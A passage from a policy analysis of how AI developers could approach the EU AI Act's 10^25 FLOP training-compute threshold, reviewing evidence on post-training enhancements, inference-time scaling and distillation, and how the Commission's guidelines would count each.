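One of their cases concerns a verifier, a model that rates candidate solutions so that the system can submit the best one. Earlier verifiers had learned only from whether the final answer was right. In the original experiment, by Lightman and others, people checked every step of the solutions used to train the verifier. With the earlier kind of verifier, a smaller model solved 52% of a set of mathematics problems, and a model with about 200 times its pre-training compute solved 72%. Training the verifier on step-by-step checks raised the smaller model's score by about 8 percentage points.

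Davidson and colleagues assume that the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A 200-fold increase is then worth 20 points, and 8 points are worth

C′/C = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

By this measure, the better verifier improved the smaller model as much as training it with eight times the compute would have. This estimate is sensitive to small errors in the measured improvement because it grows exponentially with that improvement. An improvement of 6 points would have been equivalent to about 5 times the compute, and one of 10 points to about 14 times.

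Few of the experiments Davidson and colleagues reviewed included enough models to fit such a line. In most cases, they looked for a small model with the technique that beat a larger one without it, and used the ratio of the two models' training compute as a minimum estimate of the gain. For instance, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a verifier outperformed the 175-billion-parameter version without one. The larger model had used about 26 times as much training compute, so the verifier's gain was equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of more than 26.

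"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" sorts techniques for improving a trained model into five classes. Tool enhancements teach the model to use tools such as a calculator or a search engine. Prompting enhancements change the text it receives, for example by asking it to reason step by step. Scaffolding organises its work through outside software, solution choice picks among several attempts, and data enhancements improve the material for fine-tuning. Most of the techniques studied improved performance on at least one benchmark by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and for many the equivalent increase was more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, though the added cost of running the model varied a great deal.

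| Class | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning, as a share of training compute | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, with a calculator, search and other tools | More than 20 on facts and arithmetic; none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) | About 9 on two arithmetic tests; lower on many others | None | Up to 10 times |
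| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | More than 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 times |
| Solution choice | Verifier choosing among 100 answers | More than 26 on word problems | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on two science and mathematics tests; more than 67 on harder mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

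These compute requirements look very favourable for a developer just below the EU threshold. Fine-tuning a verifier, at 0.05% of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, would add only about 5 × 10^21 FLOP to the total, even if all of it counted. Most of the extra compute is used when customers run the product, and the law doesn't count that.

### How far to trust the gains

The gains in the table do not show that the developer could close its factor-of-five gap on all tasks. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took the data for each technique from a single paper. Researchers who publish a new technique tend to choose tests on which it does well. When there were several valid comparisons on one benchmark, Davidson and colleagues normally used the one with the highest gain. Many of the figures are minimums, so the actual gains could be larger than stated, but Davidson and colleagues have little confidence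 in any individual estimate.

The estimated gain from step-by-step reasoning can depend heavily on which models are compared. The high figures came from Google's PaLM family, whose largest model was trained on too little data for its size. Extra compute therefore improved it less than it should have, which made the technique look better by comparison. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with data from newer models, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation did not work. Step-by-step reasoning helps most with mathematics, and most of the new tests involved less of it, so the two sets of results are not fully comparable. But for general question answering, a gain of 1.4, the median of the seven, would leave most of a fivefold gap open.

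A technique can also have a high gain without being good, if training compute does little to improve the score. When the line for plain models is nearly flat, even a small improvement corresponds to an enormous amount of compute. A fitted line gave a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark for fine-tuning on scientific text combined with majority voting, in which the system submits its most common answer. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these figures implausible. The measure is meaningless for tasks that a plain model cannot do at all, such as running code over several days.

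A developer also can't multiply the gains from different techniques to get the total. On a test of grade-school mathematics, the same fine-tuning had an estimated gain of 5, and adding majority voting raised it only to 6. AlphaCode, a programming system from Google DeepMind, combined six techniques for a total gain of about 6 on its benchmark, and three of the six lowered the score when the researchers added them. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns generally diminish, but they had too little data to measure this.

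The developer's rival can use these techniques too, and may benefit more from them, because step-by-step reasoning usually helps large models more than small ones, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. Most of the surveyed experiments were also run far below today's scale. The model behind Toolformer took 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, less than 1/600 of the EU threshold. Heim and Koessler conclude that such techniques will make models more capable in absolute terms but are unlikely to let them catch up with models trained on orders of magnitude more compute. The developer in the example only has to make up a factor of five, so their doubt applies less strongly to it than to a developer hoping to make up a factor of a hundred.

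The 2023 figures are also out of date because they describe additions to models that had little or no training in how to use them. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning into training, so a gain measured against a plain model from 2022 overstates what the same prompt would add to a reasoning model now. In 2025, Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers gave scores from before and after reasoning training but did not convert the differences into compute-equivalent gain. One of their examples is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

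That reasoning training took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model, compared with the 1% typical of the older techniques. Reasoning compute was also growing about tenfold every three to five months at the time. Under the EU's rules, reasoning training counts towards the total because it changes the weights. A developer could use 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and another 1.6 × 10^24 for reasoning and remain just below the threshold, but it would have to do less pre-training than the threshold would otherwise allow.

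## Spending more computation at use

A developer just below 10^25 FLOP has little room for more training. But the EU total excludes the compute a finished model uses to answer requests, so the developer can let its model work on each request for as long as customers will pay and wait. The main ways to improve answers with this extra compute are longer reasoning, repeated sampling and search.

### Longer reasoning, repeated sampling and search

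In longer reasoning, the model writes out its working before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can split a problem into steps, build on intermediate results and correct mistakes. When fixing the billing bug, it might work out how the database stores a return before it changes any code.

In repeated sampling, software gives the model the same problem many times. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. A selector then chooses among them by running each attempt through tests, having another model score it, or taking the most common answer (majority voting).

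Search applies selection to unfinished work. The model proposes several next steps, a checker scores them, and the software continues from the most promising one. If that path fails, it returns to an earlier point and tries another. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes search as a hybrid of the other two methods and notes that the best mix depends on the model, the difficulty of the task and the available compute.

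*Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared longer reasoning with majority voting on mathematics problems, using a 32-billion-parameter model. Longer reasoning needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy, but voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster because the attempts ran in parallel.

### What a checker is worth

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

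1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance per attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

Coverage is the share of problems solved in at least one attempt. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults with automatic tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open programming model, solved 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

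If each attempt had a 15.9% chance of fixing any given fault, the model would have fixed practically all of them in 250 attempts. The actual result was much lower, which means the model's chances varied a great deal from fault to fault, and more attempts help little when the chance is close to zero.

High coverage only helps a user who can pick out the right attempt. Suppose the tests for the billing bug pass every correct repair but also let through a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the scaffold stops at the first repair that passes. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance that this repair is correct is only

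p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

If 5% of attempts are correct, and the tests pass every correct attempt and 5% of wrong ones, an attempt that passes has a 51% chance of being correct, however much the developer spends on further attempts. Reducing the share of wrong attempts that pass to 1% raises that chance to 84%. Past a certain number of attempts, the developer gains more from better tests than from more inference.

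Majority voting needs no tests, but it works only when the correct answer is the most common one. If a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, twenty attempts will almost certainly include a correct one. The wrong answer will still tend to win the vote, and more attempts make that more likely.

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) reports the same contrast in AlphaCode's results. When any correct program among the samples counted as a success, AlphaCode's score kept rising with more samples. When it could submit only ten programs, its score levelled off because the filter did not always keep the best ones. On mathematics problems, the score of Google's Minerva model levelled off even when any correct sample counted as a success.

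They expect checking to be easy only for tasks with a concrete goal in a formal system, and give hacking and chip design as examples that might matter. Sampling may help most on only a few tasks, but some of these worry regulators, which is awkward for a compute threshold. In hacking, for example, an attacker can often tell at once whether a break-in has worked.

### The exchange rate between inference and training

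In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that a developer can usually reduce training compute by about 2 orders of magnitude, at the same performance, by using 2 to 3 orders of magnitude more inference compute per request. Gains usually plateau after that, but they continue further in mathematics and coding, where 5 to 6 orders of magnitude more inference compute can reduce training compute by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude.

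These figures come from Villalobos and Atkinson, who attached narrower conditions to them:

| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that need no specific facts or very narrow skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks with step-by-step reasoning, or that split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
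| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The usual rate in Pistillo and Villalobos is therefore the rate for tasks that involve reasoning. Villalobos and Atkinson observed the longest range only in coding and formal mathematics, and had low confidence in it because they extrapolated far beyond their data.

The developer in the running example needs to replace a factor of five in training compute. At the usual rate, replacing each order of magnitude of training compute takes 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference compute, so the smaller model needs between 5^1 = 5 and 5^1.5 ≈ 11 times its normal inference compute. At the rate for most language tasks, the upper figure rises to 5^2 = 25.

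The smaller model also needs less compute to run. When developers scale parameters and training tokens together, training compute grows with the square of the parameter count, while inference compute per token grows only linearly. The planned larger model, with five times the training compute, would therefore use √5 ≈ 2.2 times as much inference compute per ordinary answer. Five to 11 times the small model's normal inference compute is then about 2 to 5 times what the larger model would use per answer.

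This estimate assumes that the exchange rate is the same for small and large gaps, that both models normally write answers of similar length, and that the larger model gets no extra inference. It also assumes that the developer cut parameters and data in balance. If it had kept the data and cut the parameters to 100 billion, answering would take about 1 to 2 times as much computation as with the larger model. If it had kept all 500 billion parameters and cut the data, answering would take 5 to 11 times as much.

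The baseline is also somewhat uncertain. Pistillo and Villalobos measure the extra inference relative to the smaller model's normal level, but Villalobos and Atkinson appear to measure it relative to the larger model's. In their AlphaCode example, the smaller model uses about 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference than the larger one uses without extra sampling, and about 3 orders of magnitude more than its own normal amount. If the larger model is the baseline, closing the gap takes 5 to 11 times the larger model's inference even when the cuts are balanced.

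Pistillo and Villalobos also miscount in their own example. They raise the inference compute of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP per request. This is an increase of four orders of magnitude, but they count it as three, equivalent to about two orders of magnitude of training compute. Under their general rule, gains plateau after an increase of at most three orders of magnitude, so outside mathematics and coding the last tenfold increase might achieve nothing.

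The rate at which inference compute can replace training compute also changes with the level of performance. Villalobos and Atkinson tested programs that play the board game Hex by searching through possible moves. For weak players, cutting training compute tenfold took about 40 times more inference compute. For strong players, cutting training compute 40-fold took about 13 times more, and near perfect play the trade-off disappeared.

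### Measurements since 2024

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studied how best to spend a fixed inference budget on difficult prompts. Adapting the method to each prompt's difficulty was more than four times as efficient as choosing the best of N complete answers. At equal FLOP, a small model with extra inference could beat one 14 times its size, but only on problems that the small model already solved some of the time. With the same training data, a model 14 times as large would need 14 times the training compute, well beyond the factor of five.

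*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) used a separate model to score the steps of each solution and guide the choice among solutions. With this help, a 1-billion-parameter model outperformed one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 and on a 2024 mathematics competition. The best method depended heavily on the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem. These results show what a small model can do with a good scorer, but they are weak evidence about tasks for which nobody has one.

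*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses published test results of recent models to estimate how much computation at use can replace computation in training. Leading models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on the science test GPQA Diamond, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but its token counts differ by about 1.16 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 14.

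At a factor of five, these two rates imply that the smaller model uses about 6 to 10 times as many tokens as the larger one. Each of its tokens takes less compute, so under the square-root rule its compute per answer would be roughly 3 to 4 times the larger model's. This agrees with the estimate of 2 to 5 times, but the evidence is weak. Ruiloba Portilla relied on estimates of training compute for most closed models, and his groups mix models from different dates, so some of the smaller ones may have benefited from newer training methods.

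His comparison of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b avoids the problem of dates, because OpenAI released both together. The larger model took nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every inference budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from extra tokens, which widened the gap between the models. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more, so the gap narrowed.

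### Token budgets in cyber tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how inference budgets affect performance on hacking tasks. Its standard tests stop each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, which AISI calls a relatively low limit. AISI keeps the limit because models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate their time horizon, which is the length of task (measured in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate.

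AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks in one set of short hacking exercises were solved only in attempts of 10 million tokens or more. For the leading models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the time horizon at 80% success from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

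These budgets do not translate directly into training compute saved. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. Some of the benefit of a larger budget is therefore that the agent can finish long tasks, though a model without the necessary skill may not finish them at any budget.

On two simulated networks, AISI found gains of up to 59% when it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of a plateau. Better models made a larger difference. On a 32-step attack with 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. The two models differ in much more than training compute, but the comparison suggests how large a gap a weak model would have to close. In AISI's short exercises, each doubling of the token budget added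 about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so further gains on hard tasks soon require very large budgets.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the institute (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026) also ran six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. In one condition the models received feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct, and in the other they received only confirmation that it had arrived. Repeated submissions helped on all five benchmarks. Feedback on correctness mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and on SWE-Bench Pro, a software test.

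Customers rarely have a perfect judge to tell the model when to stop, so the scores with feedback overstate what the developer's product would achieve on many tasks. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Newer models generally gained more from large budgets than older ones, which makes it harder for a developer to catch a stronger rival with inference alone.

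### Ord's challenge to the thresholds

The philosopher Toby Ord draws the broadest conclusion from the exchange rate. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, he proposes a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training compute + 0.7 × orders of extra inference compute.

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference would then perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. By the same rule, the developer in the running example could make up the missing factor of 5 in training compute by using ten times the inference, since 10^0.7 ≈ 5.

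Ord also points out that a developer doesn't have to increase inference on every request. It could use 100,000 times the normal amount on a few important tasks, whereas a larger model costs more to run on every task. The average cost per answer is therefore a poor guide to the risk of misuse, because someone who wants help with one attack may be willing to pay thousands of times the usual price.

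The main weakness of the argument, as Ord recognises, is that many techniques reach a plateau, beyond which more inference does not improve performance. A model at the level of GPT-4 might not be able to use 100,000 times its normal compute effectively. He expected developers to raise these plateaus, and cited OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. But o3 is a different model with its own reasoning training, so the example does not show that an existing model could use the same increase.

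Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns in every half-year of releases he examined. He also found that models with more training compute scored higher at any inference budget. He thinks this weakens Ord's argument. He did not study repeated sampling, the technique whose gains extend furthest when answers are easy to check. He wrote the analysis as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed a treaty that relies on compute thresholds.

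Ord (2025) later took a milder position in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, writing that inference scaling "complicates" thresholds, where his earlier paper had spoken of breaking them. He adds that models trained with a lot of compute can use extra inference too, and that the most capable systems will probably still be among them. A smaller model with enough inference may still reach a dangerous level of ability.

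### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1 made the combination of reasoning training and long answers prominent in 2024. As Ord recounts, OpenAI's announcement showed that o1's score on a mathematics competition rose with more reinforcement learning during training and also with more compute per answer. Of these, only the training compute counts towards the EU total. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used for either, so outsiders cannot tell how much of o1's advantage a training threshold would miss.

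DeepSeek-R1 is the usual example of a model below the threshold that caught up in performance. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, puts its training compute at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP and says it matched o1's reported performance. The poster presents this as a case of extended inference making up for limited training, but does not explain where the compute figure comes from.

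The standard formula gives a similar number. DeepSeek built R1 on its base model V3, which by the company's published figures uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training therefore took about

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Counting all 671 billion parameters would wrongly give about 6 × 10^25, well above the EU threshold.

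Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training added a fifth to this figure for R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, which brings the total to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. R1 itself went through further training stages, so its total would differ somewhat, but it would have to be two and a half times as large to reach 10^25 FLOP.

R1-Zero's large gain on the 2024 mathematics competition resulted from this training, so the training compute behind it counts toward the EU total. But the training also taught the model to reason at greater length, and the higher score depends on the compute used for those longer answers. Comparing scores before and after training doesn't show how much of the gain came from the longer answers and how much from the training itself. If Ord is right that older models cannot use much extra inference, giving the base model the same number of tokens without this training would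 probably have raised its score far less.

DeepSeek's R1 shows that a model can match a leading reasoning model, at least on some tests, while staying below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, even with its reasoning training included. It is weak evidence that a developer can move capability out of training and into inference. OpenAI's o1 also reasons at length, so extra inference alone does not explain how R1 caught up. More efficient training may explain much of R1's progress. OpenAI has not disclosed whether o1 is above the threshold. DeepSeek also used R1's outputs to train much smaller models, which gained some of R1's reasoning ability without repeating its training.

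## Distillation from a larger model

Longer answers and repeated attempts cost a developer money on every request, while distillation is paid for once, during training. The student is then as cheap to run as any other model of its size. However, distillation requires an existing larger model, and the EU total for the student excludes the compute used to train that larger model.

### Probabilities or text

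At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Suppose a line in the shop's documentation reads "the database stores returns as" and the next word is "negative". Ordinary training pushes the model towards "negative" and treats every other word as equally wrong. A teacher might give "negative" 70%, "separate" 25% and all other words 5% between them. In the first form of distillation, the student learns to reproduce these probabilities by minimising

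−Σ p(a) × log q(a),

where the sum runs over all tokens a, p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. Ordinary training uses the same formula with p set to 1 for the word that actually came next and 0 for the rest. The teacher's probabilities therefore carry information about near misses that the plain text lacks. This is only one explanation of why the method works, and researchers have not agreed on any.

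In the other form, the teacher generates text and the student trains on it as ordinary text. The training data contains only the words the teacher produced, but the developer can discard bad answers and doesn't need access to the teacher's internal probabilities. On-policy distillation combines the two forms. The student generates its own answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token in them, so training corrects mistakes the student actually makes.

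### What the student learns

DeepSeek's published results for the small models it trained with R1 show how much capability a larger model can transfer through text alone. The company fine-tuned open models, including Alibaba's Qwen, on about 800,000 examples curated with R1, and did no reinforcement learning on them afterwards. The compute figures below for the two student models are calculated with the standard formula from Alibaba's published parameter and token counts.

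| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | 2024 mathematics competition | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10^24 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | About 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student with 7 billion parameters | About 9 × 10^23 | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |

The larger student performs almost as well as R1, but Alibaba had already used almost as much compute to train it as DeepSeek used for R1. Its results show that a model with a strong base can learn to reason with little additional compute. If the distillation examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training on them once took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.02% of the student's total. When DeepSeek instead ran reinforcement learning on a base model of the same size, the model reached only 47% on the mathematics competition. The smaller student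 is the better comparison for the running example, because its compute is between a fifth and a fourth of R1's. It scored 22 to 28 percentage points below R1.

Distillation transfers facts less easily than methods. Microsoft's phi-4, which trained largely on synthetic data with GPT-4o as its main teacher, beat GPT-4o by 56% to 51% on graduate-level science questions in Microsoft's own tests. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, phi-4 scored 3% against GPT-4o's 39%, partly because Microsoft had trained it to decline when unsure. A small model can store fewer facts, and a teacher's worked solutions contain few of them. Retrieval may supply some of the missing facts.

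A student can also lose ability on tasks it wasn't trained on. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) distilled the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 into the 8-billion-parameter version using three narrow data sets. The student reached 99.3% of its teacher's score on tasks like those in the training data, but its score on other tasks fell 3.7% from its level before distillation, even though the teacher was generally better at them. A developer who reported only the first result could claim near parity with the teacher without disclosing that the student had become slightly worse at other tasks.

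In pre-training, by contrast, *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that distillation improves performance on unfamiliar text more readily than on text like the training data. One weak teacher, with 700 million parameters, made the student 0.3% worse at predicting familiar text and 1.6% better at predicting unfamiliar text. The best gains across all teachers were 4.3% on familiar text and 8.9% on unfamiliar text. Breadth may explain the difference between the two findings, since pre-training covers a wide range of text, whereas the Qwen3 experiment corrected the student on a few kinds of problem.

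Even within reasoning, distillation helps with some kinds of problem more than others. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) trained student models on teachers' step-by-step solutions to 15 kinds of reasoning problem. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation had little or negative effect on four of the 15 kinds, three of which were logic puzzles. For a developer who wants to match a general-purpose model, these gaps matter more than the average score.

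### How much training compute it saves

Pistillo and Villalobos estimated in 2025 that distillation reduces the compute needed by up to about tenfold. They cited Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT and used a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and TinyBERT, which is 7.5 times smaller than the BERT model it learned from. MiniMA used a fiftieth of the compute of its teacher, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For related reinforcement learning methods that reuse trained agents, they cited 10- to 15-fold savings for matching the earlier agent and 2- to 5-fold savings for surpassing it.

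Most of these examples compare a student's size or compute with its teacher's, which shows a saving only if the student performs as well. Pistillo and Villalobos assume that it does when they treat a tenfold difference in size as a tenfold saving. Their evidence from MiniLLM is better designed because it compares distilled models with undistilled ones at equal performance. The best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. In the running example, compute would still have to fall by a further factor of two.

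Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early student of BERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. But its developers started with the trained weights from half of BERT's layers. The EU counts the compute used to produce any weights a developer starts from, so the total for a student made this way would include its teacher's training compute.

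In the most systematic study so far, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts the student's error. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's own error. A better teacher usually helps, but if the teacher is too good, its predictions become too hard for the student to imitate and the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. A developer may therefore get a better student from a middling teacher than from its best model.

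Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training always matches distillation given enough data or compute. Distillation is more efficient only below a compute limit that rises with the student's size, and only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. A company that would have to train a teacher for a single student should put that compute into the student instead. For a developer near the EU threshold, this advice is reversed, because the EU counts compute used for the student but not compute used to train the teacher. The experiments used models far smaller than those near 10^25 FLOP, so the formula gives a rough estimate of the limit at that scale.

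### A worked count

Suppose the student has 30 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Its teacher uses 200 billion parameters for each token and took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, five times the threshold. The teacher writes 20 trillion tokens. The developer keeps the best tenth, so 2 trillion of the student's 10 trillion training tokens come from the teacher. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token:

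2 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

Because the data is private, the discarded nine-tenths count as well. The student's total is

1.8 × 10^24 + 8 × 10^24 = 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP,

just below the line. The total depends heavily on how the developer obtains the same student:

| How the teacher contributes | Teacher compute counted (FLOP) | Student's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Writes 20 trillion tokens; developer keeps a tenth | 8 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^24 |
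| Writes 40 trillion tokens; developer keeps a twentieth | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Writes 4 trillion tokens; developer keeps half | 1.6 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Writes 2 trillion tokens; developer keeps all of them | 8 × 10^23 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Writes 20 trillion tokens; developer publishes the data | None | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Supplies probabilities for 10 trillion existing tokens | Probably 4 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^24 |

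The strict selection in the first row keeps total compute only just below the 10^25 threshold. If the developer uses another model to score all 20 trillion tokens, the European Commission's general rule probably counts that compute too, because the guidelines exclude only the training of auxiliary models. A scorer with more than 5 billion parameters would push the total over the threshold. An error within the permitted 30% could also push it over.

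Publishing the data would give rivals 2 trillion tokens of selected training material. It is also unclear whether the Commission would still count the 18 trillion discarded tokens if the developer published only the rest. If the Commission did count them, the total would be 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and publication would have achieved very little.

In practice, developers have generated much less data relative to training, and Epoch AI calls even phi-4 a relatively extreme case. If generation took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, as it did for phi-4, the student's total would be about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer could then train a much larger student with the same teacher and stay under the threshold.

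Distillation through probabilities can further reduce the counted compute. Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick alongside a much larger teacher, Behemoth, using a method called codistillation. By Meta's published figures, Behemoth uses 288 billion parameters per token and Maverick trained on about 22 trillion tokens. Running the teacher over all that text would take about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU threshold on its own. But a teacher that is still in training has to process its text anyway, and the student can reuse the resulting probabilities. Those operations then arguably belong to the teacher's training, which the guidelines exclude. On that reading, the counted teacher compute in the last row of the table would fall from 4 × 10^24 towards zero.

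### One model or two

Excluding the teacher's training is hard to reconcile with the lifecycle rule in the same guidelines, under which a provider's later work on a model does not create a new one. In explaining that rule, the European Commission cites distillation as a technique that can make it unclear where one model ends. If a student is a later stage of its teacher, the two are one model with one compute total, which is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in the worked example.

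However, the list of exclusions covers the training of parent models "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". The drafters evidently considered the case in which teacher and student are the same model, and excluded the compute there too. But under the guidelines, any compute that contributes directly to a model's weights should also count, so in that case the teacher's training falls under both the exclusion and the rule for counting compute.

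The most likely way to reconcile them is to ask whether the student had a large pre-training run of its own. The guidelines describe such a run as the foundational training that builds a model's general capabilities. The student in the example started from random weights and trained on 10 trillion tokens, so it has its own lifecycle, and the exclusion applies to its teacher. If a company instead makes a student by cutting layers out of the teacher and briefly training what remains, the student has no such run. It looks like further development of the teacher, and the rule on existing weights leads to the same result.

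Whether the student falls within the teacher's lifecycle, and so counts as the same model, matters even if the teacher's compute is left out of the student's total. If the Commission has already classed the teacher as posing systemic risk, a student that counts as the same model is also in that class, regardless of its own total. A developer relying on distillation to avoid that class therefore needs the student to count as a separate model and to stay below the compute threshold.

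### A teacher that stays in-house

A developer might train the teacher above the threshold and never release it. Pistillo and Villalobos call this an "incognito" model, and note that the plan depends on whether regulators check for models used only internally. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an article for the law firm Fenwick, describes a version in which the company never markets or uses the teacher in the EU, but says it may fail because the Act allows the student to be classified by its capabilities. Classification by capability is the stronger legal obstacle, but it requires testing that shows the student matches the most advanced models.

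It is uncertain whether the teacher has to meet the EU duties. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a developer could argue that generating training data for another model counts as development. But the European Commission regards a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to providing a product to others. If the student could not exist without the teacher's data, the Commission could argue that generating the data was such a process. The Commission's guidelines do not settle whether a process that ended before the product's launch qualifies.

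Even if the Commission won that argument, the developer would have to meet the duties for the teacher, but the student would still be counted at its own, lower compute total. The Commission would at least learn that the teacher existed and could ask what the developer had trained with it.

A developer may distill from an unreleased teacher without intending to avoid a compute threshold. When Meta released the smaller Llama 4 models in April 2025, their teacher, Behemoth, was still in training and unreleased. According to Epoch AI, developers usually distill large models into smaller ones because the smaller models run faster and need less hardware.

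### Distilling somebody else's model

A company without a large model can buy answers from one through an API. It usually gets the text without the full token probabilities, and it pays by the token. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the 20 trillion tokens in the worked example would cost $200 million, several times the chip cost of training the teacher. The 4 billion tokens assumed for DeepSeek's examples would cost $40,000. Buying answers is therefore a poor substitute for pre-training, but it is a practical way to copy a style of reasoning into an existing model.

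The EU's rule on private synthetic data applies regardless of who owns the chips, so a company that trains its own model on purchased answers should count the operations the seller used to generate them. It often won't know how many parameters the seller's model has, so it can only estimate that count. If it instead fine-tunes another company's open model, the operations involved are usually far below the one-third limit for modifications, so it does not become the provider of the modified model under that test.

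Large AI companies generally forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done so, but it did not publish enough evidence for outsiders to judge. Breaching these terms is a matter between the companies and does not change the compute count. But a company that breached them has a reason not to disclose where its data came from, which limits what a regulator can find out.

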